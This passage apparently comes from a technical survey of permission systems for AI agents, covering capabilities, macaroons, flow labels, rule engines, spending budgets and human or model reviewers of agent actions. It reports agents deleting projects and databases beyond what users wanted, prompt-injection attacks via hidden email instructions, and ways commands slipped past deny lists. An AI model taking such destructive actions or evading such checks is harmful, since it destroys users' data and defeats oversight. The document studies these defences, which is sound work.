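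Restoring an old version can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made another edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the original. This erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials. Merging the versions kept the edit when it was in a different paragraph, but when both edits were on the same line, the software left the conflict for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so the undo would have passed a simple check.

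Several designs address stale copies. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a database that can move a branch's starting point to the latest version of the data. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026), the first of several competing branches to commit invalidates the others. Atomix cancels a task if the data it relied on has changed. In the accounts assistant's case, Atomix's approach would detect Ben's payment, provided the system had a record that the assistant's payment depended on the invoice's status.

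A copy also has to include enough for the agent to do its job, or people will look for a way around the restrictions. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Progressive permission is meant to prevent this by letting users loosen one rule at a time instead of removing the whole sandbox. The compromise seems sensible, but it relies on users choosing carefully. In the 112 routine tasks, a script took the user's place, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results therefore show how often YoloFS prompts for permission, but not how well people respond.

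## Do capability systems supply what flow policies lack?

Staging delays a wrong action until someone can check it, whereas a capability system tries to make the action impossible by giving the agent only the rights its task needs. Researchers have designed computers around capabilities since the 1960s. The best-known argument for them concerns a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records even though the operating system had enforced its rules correctly.

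### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events took place about eleven years earlier. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file called STAT, which was in SYSX too. To let the compiler write to STAT, Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

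The same directory held the company's billing file, BILL. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's licence only for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses authority it holds for one purpose to do something else.

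The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. A check for the name BILL would have protected only one file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

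An integrity label could have protected BILL by barring influence from users' programs. But the statistics describe those programs, so the policy would have to let them influence STAT. A user could then have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the destination for the debugging output. Ordinary labels treat the debugging output and the statistics update alike, because both carry information from the user's program, through the compiler, to STAT. Hardy warns anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities that STAT needs protection too.

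In Hardy's solution, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. The compiler presents the matching capability for each write. A user who has no capability for STAT or BILL can't send debugging output to either file by typing its name. Capabilities therefore distinguish two writes with the same source and destination by the authority behind each.

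### Names, keys and file handles

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why it matters that a capability combines an object's name with the right to use it. The paper compares ambient authority to a building whose doors open for any recognised person. Giving people keys is an improvement because they have to choose which one to use, but someone who tries every key until a door opens can still enter the wrong room. Protection is strongest when no one can refer to an object without also having the right to use it. An outsider then can't name a forbidden object and have a deputy use its own authority to access it.

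In Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), the example is two Unix commands that copy a file:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The first command passes two file names to `cp`. Since the user might name any file, `cp` needs all the user's authority over files. In the second, the user's command line opens both files and passes the open file handles to `cat`. `cat` needs no other authority for this job, although today's systems still run it with the user's full authority.

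Many agent tools resemble `cp`. The accounts assistant writes "Harlow" and "12400" as text, and the payment tool supplies the authority to pay. A tool more like `cat` would accept only a reference to an invoice that the bookkeeper had already chosen.

Capabilities don't stop a language model from becoming a confused deputy, though. If the assistant's task requires both the ledger and a mail tool that can reach anyone, it holds both rights, and a stranger's hidden instruction can still make it use them together. Miller and colleagues say a deputy must track the purpose of each authority it holds. A programmer can write a compiler that does this, but nobody knows how to guarantee it in a model whose next tool call depends on everything in the conversation. Capabilities prevent failure A, the theft of the ledger, only if the assistant lacks one of the two rights, for example because its mail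 capability reaches only Harlow.

### Narrowing a right and taking it back

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that carries its own restrictions, and that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a code that protects them. HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message, computes the code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

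Suppose the accounting application holds a secret key K and issues a macaroon with a random identifier. A program working for the bookkeeper then adds three caveats:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = pay")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice = Harlow, March")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount ≤ £1,240")

The assistant receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but not the earlier codes. It can add an expiry time, using s₃ as the key for the next step, and pass the result to another agent. But it can't remove the limit on the amount, because that would require s₂. When a request arrives, the application recomputes the chain from K, compares the final code and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

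Some caveats require proof from another service. The bookkeeper's program could require a fresh confirmation from the firm's approval system, so that the macaroon worked only after a manager had approved the payment. This makes the credential more flexible than a fixed list of permissions, but someone still has to decide which proofs to require.

The chain alone doesn't make a macaroon single-use, because the final code is just as valid the second time. Some program has to record that the right has been used, and the choice of program matters for failure C, where the first payment goes through but the call times out. If a program between the assistant and the application cancels the right as soon as it forwards the request, and the request is then lost, Harlow goes unpaid and the assistant can't try again. The accounting application can avoid this by marking the right as used in the same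 step that commits the payment, just as a well-formed pay_invoice would mark the invoice as paid.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues list four ways to revoke a credential. The issuer can make it expire quickly, require recent evidence that it still applies, check an outside record such as a revocation list, or divide the authority among several credentials that the holder must collect again. A short expiry time is simple, but it may interrupt a long task.

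Capabilities inside a single computer can be revoked by an older method, which David Redell described in 1974. The bookkeeper gives the assistant access to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the payment tool, instead of direct access to the tool. To revoke that access, she tells the forwarder to stop. The assistant still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the payment tool, and neither can any agent that received the capability from the assistant. A forwarder between Summer Yue's agent and her inbox could have stopped the deletions without the agent's cooperation, provided she could turn it off from her phone.

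### A right to pay Harlow once

Suppose the bookkeeper gives the assistant a right to pay Harlow's March invoice once, up to £1,240. This allows the correct payment but blocks the £12,400 payment in failure B, which exceeds the limit, and the duplicate in failure C, which is a second use. The assistant also has no right to delete anything, so it can't delete Harlow's record as in failure D. Ordinary flow labels can't prevent these failures because everything the assistant has read is trusted.

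The right still allows a payment of £124, because that is also within the limit. The bookkeeper could prevent this by specifying the exact amount.

She can do this because she knows whom to pay and how much. But she might say only "pay what is outstanding" when the firm has twelve unpaid invoices totalling £18,600. A right to pay suppliers up to that total would allow the assistant to send Harlow £12,400. A better right would allow one payment for each invoice marked as unpaid, for the recorded amount. This again stops failures B, C and D, but the firm may be disputing one of the invoices, and a supplier may have agreed by email to reduce another.

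Write G for the set of actions that a grant permits, and R for the set of actions that would be right for the task. Then:

the grant blocks every wrong action ⇔ G ⊆ R

To be sure of meeting this condition, whoever issues the grant must already know enough about R to leave out the wrong actions. A bookkeeper who names Harlow and £1,240 has supplied that knowledge. If she asks the assistant to work out what is outstanding, and the same model writes the grant, a misread amount could appear in both the grant and the payment.

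Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing such tasks in stages. The bookkeeper could first let the assistant read the invoices. The assistant would then propose twelve payments, and once she approved them, the system would issue a narrow right for each. This limits the assistant's power while it investigates and gives her something specific to check. But if she missed an improper payment on the list, the system would still issue a right to make it.

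### What a permission lets an agent cause

Narrowing a right limits which tools the agent may call, but the damage it can cause depends on what those tools do. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions cover the actions it may perform on objects it can reach directly. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs.

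Alan Karp, a capability researcher, gave an example in a discussion that Nicol (2026) started in *Permity*. Only an administrator and the web server have permission to read a website's home page file. But the server shows the page to anyone who asks, so every visitor has the authority to see the file's contents. Someone who looked only at the permissions might think it safe to keep secrets there.

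Similarly, the agent that wiped a live database through Prisma had permission to run a comparison command, which gave it the authority to erase every table. Karp adds that authority changes when the called object's behaviour changes, even if the permission stays the same. If an update made pay_invoice close a supplier's account after the final payment, the bookkeeper's narrow right to pay Harlow would also carry the authority to close Harlow's account, without anyone reissuing the right.

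Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound a program's authority. The first looks only at how permissions connect the programs, and assumes that each program will do anything its permissions allow. The second also considers what some of the programs actually do. An analyst using the first would have to assume that the forwarder might give the assistant direct access to the payment tool, but the forwarder's few lines of code show that it won't.

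*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these limits. Nobody can determine a language model's behaviour by reading code, so a cautious designer has to assume the model will do the worst it can. The designer can still analyse and rely on small, predictable programs around the model, such as forwarders and payment tools.

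### Boebert's objection

Even if narrow rights can stop failures that labels miss, they may not be able to replace labels. In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that a computer with capabilities as its only access control can't enforce the classical confidentiality rules, under which a program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it.

Miller and colleagues reconstruct his argument with two users and two areas of memory. Alice and the Low area are at the lower level, and Bob and the High area are at the upper level. A trusted program gives each user only the capabilities that the rules permit.

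1. Alice has a capability to write to Low, since it is at her own level.
2. She stores a copy of that capability in Low, as if it were data.
3. Bob is allowed to read Low, so he can pick up the capability.
4. Bob reads a secret from High and uses Alice's capability to write it to Low.

Each step uses only capabilities that Alice and Bob hold, but the secret ends up where Alice can read it.

Miller and colleagues dispute the second step, which assumes that anyone who can write data can also write capabilities. In nearly all capability systems, the operating system or programming language distinguishes capabilities from data and requires a separate right to transfer capabilities. If no one has the right to transfer capabilities between the levels, Bob can't get Alice's capabilities, and both confidentiality rules hold. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that any capability system that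 controls data and capability transfers independently can enforce the rule about writing.

Miller and Shapiro also give a short program that provides a one-way channel. One object lets the lower-level user store a number, and another lets the higher-level user read it. Since the channel accepts only numbers, neither user can send a capability through it. They quote Boebert, who later called his own paper "no more than an offhand remark".

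*Capability Myths Demolished* didn't persuade everyone. USENIX Security rejected it, according to *Notice of New Thread* (Miller, 2003). In 2015, two members of a cryptography mailing list criticised it in a thread of the same name. Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015), complained that the paper answers each criticism by pointing to an extension of the capability model. Gutmann (2015) thought that anyone could demolish myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that didn't have to work in practice. *SoK* (2026), a review of capability operating systems, reports that the field still lacks a consensus on what capabilities are for.

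Leichter's complaint is weaker against this part of the paper, because Boebert's own definition of a capability machine allows separate rights for data and capabilities. But Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's argument holds wherever a system can't tell a capability from ordinary data. Agents often use capabilities of this kind. Macaroons are text, and so is the token that the PocketOS agent found in a file. A language model that has read a token can copy it into an email, a public comment or another agent's instructions. To prevent this, a designer has to keep the token away from the model or use flow control to restrict where the text can go.

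Several agent systems keep credentials away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which makes requests for the agent without showing it any reusable credentials. In another system, SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and performs the operation. A confused agent could still request the wrong operation, but it couldn't give the credentials away.

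Even perfectly protected capabilities don't control what happens to information after an agent has read it. In the mailing-list discussion *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety*, Karp (2026) proposed a proxy that would hold an agent's secrets and handle all its communication. Ben Laurie asked how the proxy would recognise information that the agent had extracted from a confidential document. Karp later agreed that once an agent has data, filtering it is harder than filtering permissions. Flow labels are designed for this problem because they stay with information when an agent summarises or rewrites it.

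Jasvir Nagra had a different objection to the proxy. He argued that a system that judges each message as it goes out has already failed, and compared it to a web filter that searches incoming requests for suspicious text. Attackers find new ways to disguise their requests, and the filter also blocks harmless ones. He said that safety in a capability system should come from what somebody granted beforehand. He has a good case for payments and deletions, but the argument is less convincing for the contents of an email. The grant can name the recipient, but if it also fixed the text, the agent would have little to write.

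### When a delegation releases a secret

A firm could combine narrow rights with flow labels, but labels often refer to groups, such as "accounts staff", whose membership the authorization system controls. Adding someone to a group can therefore release information without changing the label on any document.

Arden, Liu and Myers, in *Flow-Limited Authorization* (2015), illustrate this with an employee called Bob, whose company, Acme, has labelled its trade secrets so that only employees may read them. Write *p* ≽ *q* for "*p* may act for *q*". Acme has let Bob act for its group of employees, and Bob lets a competitor, Rival, act for him:

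Bob ≽ Employees and Rival ≽ Bob, so Rival ≽ Employees

The flow rules now permit Acme's own system to send the secrets to Rival. Only Acme should have been able to declassify them, but Bob has achieved the same result by delegating his authority. Arden and colleagues call this the delegation loophole.

The accounts assistant could open the same loophole with an ordinary office tool that adds people to the accounts group. Suppose it adds Dev by mistake while setting up a new project. Dev can now read the ledger. If the assistant then posts a summary in a channel that includes Dev, the confidentiality check passes because everyone in the channel belongs to the group. The integrity check would also allow the change to the group, since the assistant has read only trusted material.

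Flow rules can also let someone keep access after their authority is revoked. Suppose Bob, an Acme employee, copies the company's client list from a file labelled for employees to one labelled for him personally. The flow rules allow this because the new label is more restrictive. When Acme fires Bob and removes him from the employee group, he loses access to the original but keeps access to the copy. Arden and colleagues call this a poaching attack.

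An authorization check can also leak information. If a firm asks an outside service to confirm a lawyer's credentials only when it is about to sue someone, the service can work out that a lawsuit is coming.

Arden and colleagues designed the Flow-Limited Authorization Model to address all of these problems. It treats delegations as information and limits who may influence or learn about them. A system deciding whether to relabel Acme's secrets can rely only on delegations that Acme trusts, so Bob's private arrangement with Rival doesn't count. To prevent poaching, the model also requires that Acme trust the decision to move the client list under a new label. Machine-checked proofs show that the model satisfies robust authorization, meaning that attackers can't influence authorization decisions or learn about confidential trust relationships.

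The model's guarantee concerns attackers. If the firm trusts the assistant to manage the accounts group, the assistant's mistaken decision to add Dev would count as a trusted delegation. A narrower right, such as one to add people only to the new project's group, could prevent that mistake.

Capabilities alone don't close the loophole. Arden and colleagues report that Asbestos, HiStar, Flume and Laminar, four flow-control systems built on capabilities, have the same weaknesses because programs can transfer capabilities and relabel information.

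### Capabilities in the code an agent writes

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) enforces both kinds of rule by having an agent act through code. The developer asks for a Haskell program of a particular type. In Haskell, a type describes both a program's result and the effects it may have on the outside world. The language model writes the program, and a type checker examines it before it runs. If the program breaks a rule in the types, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Other rules apply while the program runs.

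The ELBA system can represent access to files as capabilities. A program can read or write a file only if it has a value of type Path, which the model can't make from text. The developer might start the agent with a Path for one project folder. The agent's program can narrow it to a single file in that folder, or pass a narrower Path to a subagent. Trying to open a system file by typing its name fails the type check, and trying to reach it through a link inside the folder fails when the program runs.

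A subagent inherits its parent agent's restrictions, which the parent can tighten but not relax. For example, an accounts assistant could allow a subagent only to read a supplier's letter and return a summary. This avoids having to write a separate policy for each subagent.

ELBA checks the access itself, so an agent can't get around it by rewriting the command. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova argue that this is more reliable than matching commands against a list of forbidden patterns. In March 2026, some commands got past Claude Code's permission rules because the software compared only the first part of a compound command with its deny list. An agent can also evade such a list by running a short Python program that opens a forbidden file.

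ELBA also uses types to control where data comes from. In one test, an agent wrote bibliographies and could add an entry only if it came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. A citation counted as false if its authors, year or identifying number were wrong. Across 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. Requiring entries to come from DBLP ensures that they are genuine, but an agent could still cite a paper on the wrong subject.

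The main security tests used the Slack tasks from AgentDojo. With no attacker, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks under its policies, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long, largely because its agents write new programs in response to what they read.

Every model resisted all the standard attacks even with the policies off. To make the test harder, the researchers simulated a successful injection by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's. The next table gives each model's results out of 735 trials.

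| Model | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies on | Attacks resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 351 | 425 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 312 | 460 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 338 | 621 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 294 | 540 | 494 |

The perfect results are evidence for flow control rather than for capabilities, because these tests used an existing Haskell library that tracks labels. The file capabilities had no comparable test. The policies also prevented legitimate work. Opus 4.8, for example, completed 42% of its tasks with them and 76% without them.

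A developer could use the same approach for the accounts assistant. The accounting library could create a payment right for each invoice, with the payee and amount already fixed, and the assistant's program could pay only by presenting one. That would stop failures B and D. To stop failure C, the right would also have to disappear after one use. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova mention single-use authorizations as a possible extension. They would use linear types, which can require a program to use a value exactly once. But linear types can't show whether a payment went through before the call timed out, so the accounting application would still have to keep a record.

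### Who chooses the permissions?

Writing a narrow right by hand for every task would be tedious, so some systems choose the rights automatically. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan and limits the agent to what the user has authorized. It also ties temporary tokens to that authorization, so revoking the authorization cancels the tokens.

Zhou and Zhang point out that permissions can fit a plan exactly even when the plan requires more access than the task does. In their example, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on the user's own computer, or send a larger set of records to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it receives, although the first would produce an equally good report with less disclosure. Similarly, if the accounts assistant plans to delete Harlow's record after paying the invoice, a system that derives permissions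 from the plan will include permission to delete the record, and failure D becomes an authorized action unless the user refuses.

CAPMAS, another system in the survey, looks for permissions that match the meaning of the task and issues them as macaroon tokens. The cryptography prevents agents from adding permissions to a token when they pass it on, but the original choice of permissions may depend on a model and could still be wrong.

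AC4A addresses a different part of the problem, identifying what a tool call will access or change. Each application supplies functions that take an operation and its arguments and return the permissions the call requires. For the accounts assistant, such a function could determine that a call to pay_invoice requires permission to pay a particular supplier from a particular bank account. The system can then apply a rule about that account, regardless of the tool's name. But someone has to write these functions for each application, and if a function overlooks one of a call's effects, the agent can cause that effect without permission.

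### How permission to email Alice becomes permission to email anyone

A correct grant can still lose its restrictions on the way to the service that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, permission to send Alice one summary became a token for sending any mail. The mail service can confirm that the token is genuine but can't restore the missing conditions.

Zhou and Zhang state the requirement formally. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it. Write E(M(P)) for all the effects that those credentials and checks allow, α for a translation of those effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ for the effects that the policy permits. Then:

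α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

With the general mail token, the left side includes sending the summary to Bob and sending the firm's ledger to Alice. Neither is on the right side, so the condition fails. A system that blocked all mail would satisfy the condition, because it rules out unauthorized effects but doesn't require the system to allow useful ones.

A macaroon could carry the missing restrictions as caveats specifying Alice's address and the exact text. The mail service would have to interpret both caveats and check each message against them. If it can't, another program must check each message before it reaches the service, and the agent must have no other way to send mail. The PocketOS token, which Crane had created only to manage domains, had a similar flaw.

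A system can check the formal condition automatically only if it has an accurate description of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. Developers would have to revise a contract whenever the tool's behaviour changed. If the mail tool began sending a copy of every message to an outside archive, the user's permission to email Alice would no longer cover everything the tool did, even though its name and arguments had not changed.

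## Can rules or reviewers tell a right action from a wrong one?

A narrow grant is only as good as its writer's knowledge, and a bookkeeper has no time to write one for every request. So designers have looked for other ways to supply that knowledge. Some write rules about tool calls, keep records of earlier actions or describe what each tool can change. Others have a person or a model judge each action as it comes up.

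### Rules on a call and its arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. For the accounts assistant, the rules might be:

`allow pay_invoice when payee = "Harlow" and amount ≤ 1240`

`forbid delete_record`

Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. These two rules would stop the £12,400 payment in failure B and the deletion in failure D.

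A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent gets more information. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read mail, look up the account and send Slack messages. When the agent finds the account's name, the model restricts Slack messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

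Hidden instructions could also mislead the model that updates the policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy, P′, with the current one, P. Write A(P) for the set of calls that P allows. Progent accepts an update automatically if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, checks whether an update would allow anything new. If it would, the update needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

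Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded in AgentDojo and 70.3% succeeded in ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark. Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, while the agent remained about as useful. They measured the lower rates with every policy expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

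These tests all involved an attacker, but failures B to D don't. The solver can check that a new policy is no broader than the old one, but not that it is right. Suppose the bookkeeper doesn't mention an amount, so the first policy lets the assistant pay Harlow any sum. The model then misreads the invoice and restricts payments to exactly £12,400. Because this policy is narrower, Progent accepts it without asking anyone, and the assistant can then pay Harlow only the wrong amount.

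Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one valid product to another. They also acknowledge that users may approve a bad expansion of permissions or describe their task ambiguously. An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on its policies being correct and complete, and that people often make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

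Rules like these suit tools with structured arguments, such as a payee and an amount. But a coding agent's main tool often accepts any command as text. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, treats rules that match such text as no more than guardrails against accidents.

### Limits that several calls share

A rule that examines one call at a time can't catch failure C, because the second payment has the same payee and amount as the first. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem with delegation, in which a user authorizes an agent to buy one item and the agent passes the job to two others, each permitted to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which studies how people approve agents' actions, makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action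 "may not be located in the action".

The survey's remedy is a shared record of how much of a limit remains. Let B be the budget for a task, U the amount already used and H the amount held for payments in progress. Before an agent spends an amount x, the system checks that:

U + H + x ≤ B

If so, it adds x to H. The check and the reservation have to happen as one indivisible step, or two agents could both pass the check before either had reserved anything. In failure C, the record would develop like this:

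| Event | Used | Held | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper authorizes £1,240 | £0 | £0 | £1,240 |
| The assistant calls pay_invoice | £0 | £1,240 | £0 |
| The call times out | £0 | £1,240 | £0 |
| The assistant attempts a new payment, and the system refuses | £0 | £1,240 | £0 |
| The application confirms the first payment | £1,240 | £0 | £0 |

A reservation alone would leave Harlow unpaid if the first request never arrived, so each payment also needs an identifier that stays the same across attempts. When the assistant repeats the request with that identifier, the application can check whether it has already made the payment, and it pays only if it has not.

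Software engineers have long used such identifiers, but agents make them less reliable. Zhou and Zhang point out that the usual methods rely on a program repeating a failed request under a fixed identifier, whereas an agent may change its plan after a time-out. It might split the £1,240 into two payments of £620, or switch from pay_invoice to a bank-transfer tool, and either would look like a new operation. The reservation would still block the two smaller payments because no budget is left, but it would block the bank transfer only if that tool used the same record.

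If the bookkeeper notices the time-out and withdraws her permission, she prevents a retry but doesn't cancel the first request, which the bank may already be processing. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record until the service confirms what happened. The record would include the request, the fact that its outcome is unknown, and the version of the grant that authorized it.

With a shared record and stable identifiers, the firm could prevent failure C with certainty, which neither flow labels nor rules on a single call can do. But somebody has to set the budget and connect every tool that can spend it. Money may also stay on hold for some time when a service can't report whether a payment went through.

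### What a tool can change

Rules about tool calls assume that a tool's name and arguments give a fair idea of its effects. Effect contracts would state those effects explicitly, but they can be wrong. Zhou and Zhang note that the system may block permitted work if a contract lists an effect the tool can't have, and may miss unauthorized behaviour if the contract omits a real one.

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University tried to generate such descriptions from a tool's code instead of trusting its developer. In one example, the developer describes a tool called write_file as only writing text to a file. The tool also sends the text's length to a metrics service, which could matter to a company with confidential code. A program examines every possible path through the tool's code and produces a "synopsis" showing that the tool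 can both write files and use the network.

This analysis happens in advance, so it can't determine which file a particular call will change. A policy that allowed writing only in the user's workspace would have to reject the tool altogether. In the Brown design, the developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file when the call runs. Another analysis verifies that every effect is wrapped.

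Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Analysis combined with small sandboxes led to the right decision in all six cases, and analysis alone in five. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server was right in three cases, the same as no protection. The test was very small, and the researchers assumed that something else would supply the correct policy for each call.

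The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust and cannot analyse databases or web services. It could probably show that pay_invoice contacts the accounting service, but not that the request sends £12,400. Someone who knew the accounting application would have to provide a more detailed contract. Such a contract could still be very useful. If the description of Prisma's comparison command had stated that it erases the shadow database, a policy could have required confirmation before the agent ran it. But even a complete description of an effect does not show whether the user wanted it.

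### How carefully people approve actions

Users can miss a clearly dangerous action, even though they seem the best people to judge it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. In a more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

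The testers knew that the environment wasn't their own, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's authority, or 40.3%. They were much more vigilant than Anthropic's testers, but review with that error rate would still be a poor way to protect a database.

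The experiment also found that participants who wrote their own rules in advance did worse than those who approved each step. In the initial sample, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points, because only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from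 the action. For failure B, showing the invoice amount beside the amount the assistant wants to pay would probably help more.

People seem to review whole plans more carefully, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users may reject a plan for many reasons, so this figure doesn't show that they notice dangerous steps. Still, seeing a plan to pay Harlow and then delete its record would give the bookkeeper a reasonable chance to prevent failure D. Reviewing the plan wouldn't prevent failure B if the assistant misread the amount afterwards. Endorsing a whole email in Prudentia has the same weakness.

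### Models as reviewers

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions that could cause serious harm. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tool results. This keeps hostile text in those results away from the reviewer and prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

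A reviewer like this might well catch failure D, because the bookkeeper asked for a payment and said nothing about deleting a record. Failure B is harder to catch because the correct amount is in the invoice record, which reaches the assistant as a tool result. The reviewer would see a payment of £12,400 but have no figure to compare it with.

Anthropic first measured auto mode on its own employees' work and on artificial attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "the stale jobs" when only some of the matching jobs belonged to the user. The next table compares these results with those of the later study of paid testers.

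| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real work at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | not reported |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Auto mode, commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| Paid testers, same commands | 86.4% of 1,053 | not reported |

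Ji and colleagues warn that their 81.0% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets close together. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since the April 2026 test. But the result is still serious for this question, because an agent most needs someone to judge what the user meant when a request is vague.

The 52 real cases suggest why this is difficult. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not asked the agent to overwrite the shared history. The reviewer missed a smaller share of the artificial data leaks. Leaks may be easier to recognise because their destination is often suspicious whatever the user said, though the two sets of cases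 also differ in many other ways.

Anthropic has since begun telling the reviewer whether the agent is about to publish code to a public, private or trusted destination, and whether changes the agent is about to discard include unsaved work. The first fact works like a flow label, and the second describes the object that the agent is about to change. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after these and other improvements.

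Auto mode did especially well against prompt injection. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 attacks, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with auto mode on. The newest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so the reviewer explains only part of this result.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

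OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a reviewer in a way closer to the coarse form of the reduction. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so it does not check whether an agent is deleting the wrong file in a folder it may edit.

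### Limits, a critic and a confirmation in Chrome

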